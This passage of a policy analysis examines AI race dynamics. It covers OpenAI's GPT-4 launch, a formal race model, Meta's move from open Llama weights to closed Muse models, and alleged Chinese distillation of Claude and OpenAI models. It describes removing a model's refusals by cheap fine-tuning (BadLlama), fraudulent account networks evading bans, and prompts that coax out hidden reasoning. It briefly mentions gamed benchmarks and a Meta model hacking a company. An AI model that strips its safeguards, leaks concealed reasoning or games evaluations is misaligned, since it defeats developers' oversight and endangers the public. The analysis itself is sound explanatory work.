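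The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI wrote that recent launches had shown quiet publicity to have a limited effect when a product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT modestly, as a "research preview". OpenAI's customers were already using models of the same generation, but ChatGPT added a free chat page that anyone could understand.

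OpenAI did not delay the launch by the extra six months, to September 2023, or keep it quiet. It presented demonstrations and a long list of exam scores. The same day, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, revealed that its Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4. Microsoft had started opening the chatbot to the public in February, so some people had been using GPT-4 for about five weeks.

OpenAI described the launch in its system card as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from real use. It did not explain why it had decided against the longer delay, or say how many forecasters it had asked, which signs of acceleration they had considered or how large an effect they expected. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was wrong to go ahead. Almost any delay to a major product would reduce acceleration a little, but the benefit might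 have been too small to justify waiting. OpenAI did publish advice it had just declined to follow, which few companies do, and it admitted that its forecasting method was experimental.

OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products in other countries. Keeping the training method secret does not prevent this, because people want an equivalent once they have seen what the product can do.

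### A model of teams that cut corners

For background on acceleration risk, OpenAI referred readers to a mathematical model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

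A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ also matters. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so recklessness can decide the race when µ is small, but skill usually decides it when µ is large.

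Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. For example, two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 might have capabilities of 1.6 (team A) and 1.2 (team B).

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Lowering safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now one point higher, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and A wins without a disaster.

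If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. A chooses 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, by 0.8 to 0.6, but with a 20 percent chance of disaster. Weaker teams choose lower safety levels because they usually lose, and the risk they add hurts them only when they win.

If both teams know both capabilities, B can work out how much it must lower its safety level to win. If A stays at 0.8, B can win by choosing a level just under 0.4, and an almost 40 percent chance of success is better for B than certain defeat. A therefore has to lower its own level to 0.4, where B no longer gains from undercutting it. B could then catch up with A only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain if B won. A wins again, this time with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the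 enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

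More knowledge can make an individual race safer. If A has a capability of 1.9 and B only 0.5, A can see that it is far enough ahead to be completely safe. But when the teams are close, both know it, and the leader has to cut corners to stay in front. When teams know only their own capability, the main danger is that every team is weak, which happens less often than two teams being close once µ is large. Full knowledge is still sometimes safer overall than private knowledge. With two teams, and with e and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if each also knows the other's. In all these cases, the teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own.

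This makes OpenAI's choices in its technical report look mixed. Hiding its methods may have preserved OpenAI's lead, and in the model a longer lead leaves more room for safety. But OpenAI also published GPT-4's scores, which showed rivals how strong it was, and that is the more dangerous kind of openness in a close and hostile race. Anthropic was cautious even about demonstrations that revealed no methods, which fits the model better.

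### How well the model fits the companies

In the model, the race ends when one team wins. The real race continued after OpenAI launched GPT-4, and its competitors went on to sell models of their own. That ought to make companies less desperate than the teams in the model, because a company that loses one round can catch up in the next. But each new launch also gives rivals another reason to hurry. The assumption of a single winner fits better if AI starts to improve itself quickly, and nobody knew in 2023 how soon that might happen.

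In the model, the teams also suffer fully from any disaster they cause, which is probably too optimistic. A real company can harm many people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and may pay for only part of the damage.

The model represents trust only as a fixed level of enmity between teams, which cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this and suggested that developers could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's Charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, which would reduce the danger by removing a team from the race. OpenAI quoted this in a footnote to the system card's discussion of acceleration, but the promise applied only to the last stage before AGI, so it gave the company no reason to slow down in 2023.

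An agreement would also require a way to check that the others were keeping it. In the race model's equilibrium, each team correctly anticipates how careful its rivals will be, but a real laboratory has to guess, and may guess that they are being reckless. Outside inspection could help. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. But the center did not get the final version and could not retrain GPT-4 to look for hidden abilities. Anthropic said it planned to make commitments outsiders could understand, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. Such checks might let one company slow down on condition that another did too, a strategy the race model doesn't include.

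In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader proposed adding a government regulator. The discussion also raised the possibility that an AI needs some safety to work at all. Reinforcement learning from human feedback supports that point, since it makes a chatbot both safer and easier to sell. The model applies best to precautions with no commercial benefit to the developer, such as waiting another six months.

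### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic's delay may have postponed the rush into chatbots by a few months. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public might have discovered this kind of product before ChatGPT existed. But Anthropic was small and little known, and a release to a few businesses might have changed very little.

The restraint did not slow the large companies once ChatGPT was out. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, less than ten weeks later. By March, Vincent reported, Google and Microsoft were hurrying to add AI features to their products, often pushing aside earlier ethical concerns. Microsoft had recently laid off a team responsible for making sure its AI products followed ethical guidelines. This rush resembled what OpenAI called acceleration risk, and OpenAI's own product had caused much of it.

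Some people in the field have speculated, on little evidence, that news of Claude leaked to OpenAI's staff during 2022 and helped to prompt ChatGPT. If this is true, Anthropic still sped up its rival, even though it had given up the chance to launch first.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) saw more value in the delay. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* explains costly signals as pledges or actions that make a promise credible because breaking it would cause political, reputational or financial damage. One of the full report's three case studies covers language models. In it, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and her co-authors argued that by waiting for a similar product to appear, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to give up an advantage to avoid a rush. They thought that OpenAI's careful system card had made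 less of an impression because ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it.

The delay was certainly a sacrifice. ChatGPT became the name that people associate with chatbots, and Claude might have had a chance at that. But as a signal, the delay could hardly have reassured competitors who did not know about it, and Anthropic explained its decision publicly only in March 2023, when the delay was over. Anthropic had also tied its release to what others had already made public, so a less patient company could end the restraint at any time, as OpenAI did.

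It is even harder to tell whether OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 slowed its rivals. They took about a year to release models that were clearly as good, but they also needed chips, data and staff, and nobody outside those companies knows how much sooner a full technical report would have let them catch up.

### Why "competition" and "safety" are hard to separate

If the danger is that rivals will speed up, keeping trade secrets from them is a safety measure. A company would hide its model's size and training method whether it cared only about profit or only about acceleration risk. Even someone with access to OpenAI's records might find the same people giving both reasons for the same decision.

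OpenAI may also have withheld details of its training data to avoid legal liability. The training data for a language model likely includes copyrighted work, and by March 2023 artists and the picture agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was why OpenAI had not described its data. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

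Secrecy also reduces safety. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car, which he would not trust in snow if it had been trained only in good weather. Users who don't know what is in the training data have trouble predicting where a model will fail. Sutskever accepted that it would be good for more people to study the models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Researchers can use this access to find some failures, but they still can't see what the model was trained on.

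What each company gave up suggests somewhat different motives. By hiding the design of GPT-4, OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers but protected its business. Waiting the further six months would have meant losing sales and perhaps its lead, and OpenAI decided against it. That fits Sutskever's remark that competition mattered more at the time, though the six months of work before the launch show that OpenAI gave safety some weight. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of a safety motive, because the company gave up the chance to launch first and gained little from waiting.

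OpenAI's view of openness also changed as its competition changed. VICE reported that after the Chinese company DeepSeek won wide attention with its open models in January 2025, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. Sutskever, who had left by then, had predicted in 2023 that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

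In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI said it planned to give further details to outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name them or promise to publish their advice. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but that individual companies should not be making these decisions. She wanted agreed rules and a larger role for independent bodies in deciding whether to release a model.

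## Meta, 2024–2026: from open Llama weights to closed Muse models

While OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, Meta let anyone download its best language models, called Llama. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Meta as the largest American company to let others modify its frontier models. In April 2026 Meta launched a flagship model without publishing the weights, and since then it has published weights only for models weaker than its best.

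| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open, under Meta's own licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Open, under a standard licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open |

### Zuckerberg's case for openness in 2024

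Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" with Llama 3.1. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him on why this would not hurt Meta commercially: he expected AI to stay so competitive that opening any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage" over the next best. Meta made its money from advertising, and *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reports him saying that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to closed models. He also did not want to depend on a rival's AI the way Meta had depended on Apple, whose control of the iPhone had long limited what Meta could build.

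Many people dispute that Llama was ever strictly open source. Its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so Meta shared the models with almost everyone except its largest competitors.

Zuckerberg also argued that openness was safer. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check bad actors who have less. He rejected the race-based argument that the United States should close its models to keep them from China. He thought America's adversaries were good enough at spying to steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, so closing models would mostly deprive universities and small companies of them.

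The commercial argument works only while the next-best model is close behind, and the safety argument only where greater computing power is enough to stop an attack. That may be true of spam but is much less plausible for a released pathogen. Zuckerberg himself said on a podcast in 2024, according to Nolan, that a significant change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to open a model.

### The new laboratory and the 2025 letter

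The release of Llama 4 went badly. VentureBeat describes mixed reviews and, eventually, admissions that benchmarks had been gamed. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave the two Llama 4 models 18 and 13 points on its index, which combines many tests.

In June 2025 Zuckerberg announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put it under Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI, in which Meta had just bought a $14.3 billion stake, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). In the memo founding the unit, he wrote that Meta was starting research on models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* adds that Meta was reportedly offering researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million and OpenAI was making counter-offers.

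On 30 July Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and that superintelligence was now in sight. He said Meta wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He gave no test results and named no ability that would lead Meta to keep a model closed.

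On Meta's earnings call the same day, someone asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking had changed. He said it hadn't changed much, because Meta had always kept some of its work to itself, but he gave two reasons for opening less. Some models had become so big that few other people could use them, and he wondered whether sharing those was "primarily helping competitors". Approaching real superintelligence also brought "a whole different set of safety concerns". The first reason is hard to reconcile with his letter of a year earlier, which said that people who worried about giving away a technical advantage were missing the big picture.

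### One model closed, two opened

Muse Spark was the new laboratory's first model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as built specifically for Meta's products, with a private preview for selected partners who wanted to use it in their software. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its index. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that only the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher, though Meta admitted that Muse Spark was still behind in coding and in long tasks carried out on its own. Meta's shares rose 6 percent on the news, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

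On launch day, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would still include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Two days earlier, sources had told Axios that before opening any version, Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to ensure it added no new level of safety risk. Like Zuckerberg on the earnings call, they gave both a commercial and a safety reason.

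The first open model was Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from the larger, closed Muse Spark. With 30 billion parameters, it can run on a home computer with one good graphics card. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta checked the model against its safety standards for open models and published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets even large competitors use it freely. Zuckerberg promised that Meta would soon release the weights of an updated Muse Spark.

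Meta released the weights in October as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Wang called it the most capable American open-weight model to date. Three days earlier, Meta had announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and claimed that they rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Meta now seems to release a model's weights once it has a better model to keep closed.

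### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler, Moulange and colleagues, 2023) makes the general case against opening the strongest models, and that case does not depend on Meta's motives. The report was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

Meta learned from the first Llama, in early 2023, that a developer cannot recall weights once they are online. It gave the model only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to copy.

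Removing the safeguards is also cheap. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests in a late stage of training, and a little more training can undo this. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BadLlama* by removing the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, while leaving its other abilities intact. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open weights. Such training may stop casual misuse, but unless it is much harder to undo than Llama 2's, it won't stop a determined user with a few hundred dollars.

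The third problem is that flaws are harder to fix in open weights. When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, the developer can quickly change the model for every user. With open weights, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, and those who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

Together these problems make a mistake more expensive. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that criminals will use its model in a way that costs the public $100 million a month. If it hosts the model and takes a month to notice and block them, the expected cost is $5 million. If it has published the weights and they stay useful to criminals for two years, the expected cost is $120 million. The benefits of openness also build up over two years, so this doesn't prove that the developer should keep the model closed. But it needs much better evidence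 of safety to publish weights than to open a chat page.

Seger and colleagues thought that most models were safe enough to publish openly. They wanted developers of the most capable ones to look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving researchers deeper access and the public more say in how companies govern AI.

A company can also gather evidence by hosting a model before releasing its weights. Meta had about six months to watch how people used Muse Spark before it released an open version. This is a reasonable form of staged release, but how people use a hosted model that refuses some requests is only a rough guide to how they will use a copy that refuses nothing.

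### Marginal risk, step by step

Defenders of open models reply that critics often describe a harm without showing that open models make it worse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) proposes six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk that open models add, and includes the use of open models to find software flaws as an example.

They begin by naming a precise threat, in this case an attacker who uses a downloaded model to find an unknown flaw in a program and then breaks into computers that run it. "Cyber risk" would be too vague because it also covers writing phishing emails, which calls for different skills and defences.

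The next step is to assess the risk that would exist without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of malformed input until something breaks.

Then comes a survey of existing defences. Software companies run fuzzers on their own products, pay outsiders who report flaws, and send out repairs.

The analyst waits until the fourth step to ask what open models add compared with both older tools and closed models. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found little sign that open models added much to attackers' ability to find flaws, and judged the marginal risk low.

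The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Defenders can use the same models and search their own code before an attacker does.

The analyst states that the low estimate depended on defenders adopting new models quickly and could change as the models improved.

AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of this skill, so nobody can now assume that AI adds little to the older tools. Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and long autonomous tasks, and those abilities are useful to attackers too. But attackers could already download Chinese models that Meta itself treats as close competitors. If Meta's model is only slightly better than those, its marginal risk comes only from that improvement. Defences look weaker than they did in 2024, because a small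 hospital or town council may take months to install a patch that a large company installs in a day.

The framework is useful because it requires critics to say what has changed. Its weakness, as with OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, is that the baseline moves. When several companies publish weights, each can measure its own release against another's latest, and the total risk can rise substantially without any single release adding much.

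Kapoor et al. and Seger et al. both want developers to assess a model before they release it openly. They differ mainly over what to do when the evidence is thin. Because nobody can undo an open release, thin evidence seems a good reason to wait when a model is clearly stronger than anything people can already download, but it is a weak reason when similar models are widely available.

### Open weights as a check on power

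The strongest argument for open weights is about who controls AI. Zuckerberg made it in a 6,500-word essay that Meta published the day it released Muse Glimmer. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that the question is whether superintelligence will be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". According to Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, he wanted people, businesses, governments and different AI systems to act as checks on one another. He accepted that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons and that autonomous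 systems might escape human control. But CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* reports that he thought it worse for laboratories to withhold their models.

According to *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Memo*, an online commentary on the essay, he also warned that the balance would collapse if one laboratory's AI began to improve itself and pulled far ahead of the rest. People who believe in the race fear this outcome most. He argued that several laboratories should reach self-improving AI at roughly the same time to prevent it.

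Bostrom feared that close rivals would leave the leading developer no time for safety, whereas Zuckerberg sees close competition as protection against a single winner. Which of them is right depends on whether the greater danger is an uncontrollable developer or an uncontrollable AI. Open weights help with the first danger but may well make the second worse.

Open models also have more ordinary benefits. A bank can use one to search its own code for flaws without showing the code to another company. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings, whereas an interface shows them only what the developer permits. Zuckerberg argued that widely used open-source systems had proven more secure. That is often true of software, where outsiders find a flaw, the maintainers repair it and users update. The argument is weaker for AI, because nobody can repair a model's behaviour by correcting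 a line of code.

Zuckerberg used "distribution" to mean both publishing model weights and giving billions of people free access to AI agents that Meta would run. Free access would spread the use of AI widely, but Meta could still change an agent, raise its price or withdraw it. Only publishing the weights takes that power away from Meta, and the release of Muse Spark Open did so to some extent. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, and several hosting companies offer it, so customers can switch between them. People who use Wonder still depend on Meta.

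Computing power also limits how much control people gain from having the weights. A person with two desktop computers and a company with a data centre may have the same model, but the company can run thousands of copies at once. Zuckerberg relied on this inequality in 2024 when he argued that large institutions would be able to check bad actors, so he can't consistently claim that open weights make individuals a match for those institutions.

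### Whether safety or money closed Muse Spark

The commercial explanation fits the timing better. In 2024 Meta could give Llama away without losing sales because it did not sell access to models. By April 2026 it was offering Muse Spark to selected partners, and in his August essay Zuckerberg described an auction in which people would pay for extra computing power. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights at once, other companies could have sold access to the same model. Meta also had far more money to recover. Its capital budget for 2026 was $145 billion, most of it for data centres, and The Decoder suggested that this kind of spending would eventually have to start paying for itself.

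Llama 4's failure better explains why Meta created a new laboratory than why it stopped releasing its weights. A company with a weak model loses little by releasing the weights and may gain users. Muse Spark was the first Meta model in some time that rivals at the frontier might have wanted to copy. DeepSeek had shown what rivals could do with open weights in January 2025, when it built smaller versions of its R1 model on top of Llama. When Zuckerberg referred to competitors on Meta's earnings call six months later, he did not say which ones he meant.

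His other commercial reason, that the largest models were too big for most people to use, has not held up. Meta later released the weights of a model twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1, and people who don't own the hardware to run a model that large can rent the hardware.

Meta cannot have invented the safety rationale solely as an excuse for closing Muse Spark, because Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that he might stop opening models if their capabilities changed significantly. But Muse Spark does not seem to have been such a change. It was behind its main rivals overall and weakest in coding and autonomous work, the skills that matter most for hacking. If Meta had closed it because of its capabilities, the same reason would have applied to the open version Meta published six months later, in October, which was presumably at least as capable.

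The October release counts against the view that Meta considered Muse Spark too dangerous in itself, but it doesn't show whether marginal risk or sales was the stronger motive for waiting. Either could explain the timing. By then similar open models were available and Meta had added safety training, which would have lowered the marginal risk, and Meta also had a better model to sell. Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors and Meta's new interest in selling access make money the likelier main reason.

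The race gave Meta reasons both to restrict its models and to release them openly. Meta built an expensive laboratory to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then had work to protect from them. Competition with Chinese developers gave it a reason to release open models. When Zuckerberg announced Muse Glimmer, he asked for looser rules on training data so that American open models could lead, and he warned in his essay that slowing American releases could endanger the country's position. Opening a second-best model also lets a company that is behind get attention while giving up fairly little. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that it had struggled to keep up with rivals that kept their models closed.

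Meta could make its motives easier to judge by stating, before its next model is ready, which test results would lead it to keep the weights closed. In his essay, Zuckerberg promised independent board oversight of the safety criteria for releases, and Meta says that Muse Spark Open passed criteria drawn from its own safety framework. But the commentary on his essay points out that he named no threshold or condition under which Meta would slow down.

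## China and the United States: bans on Chinese users, distillation and open Chinese models

Competition from China gave Meta a reason to publish model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the same competition by blocking Chinese customers, and in 2026 both accused Chinese laboratories of evading the restrictions to copy their models. Most of the leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models.

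### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until 4 September 2025, Chinese companies could buy access to Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, even though Anthropic refused to sell it in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. This includes any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. For example, a Singapore firm that is 60 percent owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

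Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their employees want. A subsidiary might therefore use Claude to build something that ends up with the Chinese military. Anthropic added that these companies could use its models to advance their own AI, for example through distillation, and then compete worldwide with American and allied firms.

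Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies was new because it restricted access by ownership instead of location. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, which isn't quite right. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that ChatGPT was also unavailable there, which had helped Chinese developers build up their own products.

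The rule covers even Anthropic's weakest models, so it isn't a response to one dangerous ability. Anthropic presented it as its own policy nine months before the US government ordered limits on foreign nationals. Anthropic gave up paying customers, which suggests that it meant what it said about China, but it also has an interest in denying its product to future competitors.

OpenAI's contract generally forbids all customers, including American ones, from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

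### How distillation works

A developer can distill a model with only the access an ordinary customer has. It sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. Then it trains its own model, the student, to give a higher probability to each word of those answers. The teacher can also write exercises for the student or replace human raters in reinforcement learning.

The most useful output to collect is the teacher model's reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write out before they answer. The student model can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what to answer.

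Distillation doesn't take an enormous amount of data. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 model takes around 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The student's size limits what it can learn. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, which then took the same tests of competition mathematics (AIME), general mathematics (MATH) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond):

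| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's ability on MATH but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at the MATH results would think that distillation loses almost no ability.

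Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. That probably doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in general use, and a laboratory that wants strong reasoning still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

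Distillation also can't copy skills that the original model refuses to show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much weaker at hacking than the best American models. This may be because American models turn down many hacking requests, so a distiller collects few good examples. Anthropic's own account of Zhipu fits this explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) recounts that Zhipu first targeted the hacking skills of Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

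### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and its figures were much higher.

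| Company | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |

The companies reached Claude through services that resell access. These services run large networks of accounts, and when Anthropic bans one account, they replace it with another. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

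Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. It said that it used the request data to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that the data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

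Anthropic's claims are specific, and it would risk a lot by inventing them. But it published totals and descriptions, not the logs, so outsiders can't check them. The totals also don't measure how much the companies learned from Claude, because some of the use wasn't distillation. Alibaba also used Claude for its own engineering and research, and Moonshot sometimes used Claude in place of its own model, Kimi. Infobae reports that in one ten-day period Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

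The accused companies have said little about the details. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had received no reply from Alibaba when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), about a letter in which Anthropic accused the company of distillation. The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who described Anthropic as kicking away the ladder. In July, after American officials said that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

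In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation, and the Chinese government responded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying that the allegations were groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress its companies. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says that laboratories routinely distil their own models. It objects to false accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address. In February, Fortune (2026) had raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. So far the accusations mostly concern breaches of contract, and no court has ruled on them.

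OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) places the accusation in the context of rising tension between Washington and Beijing over the AI race. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group of them to people linked to Moonshot. The news site The Information then reported, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models.

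Anthropic's evidence that Chinese laboratories used Claude heavily looks fairly strong, even without the logs. Its evidence that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much weaker. Anthropic uses this second claim to defend US export controls on chips, which it has long supported, by arguing that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed. Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is compatible with American models having contributed significantly, but Chinese laboratories also had to do a lot of their own work.

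### Hidden reasoning and customer checks

Any customer who buys access to a model could use its answers to train another model, a technique called distillation. The new model can gain some of the original's abilities even if the developer keeps its training method secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. This is why developers now hide or summarise their models' reasoning traces.

Distillers have tried to recover the reasoning traces. In February, Anthropic described distillers prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Later, according to Infobae, Alibaba made Claude show its reasoning before answering by adding the same instruction to each request, and used the results to train its Qwen models. On the busiest day, Alibaba's roughly 3,500 accounts sent almost three million requests, or about 850 each. Hundreds of accounts sending variations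 of the same prompt look suspicious, even if no single request does.

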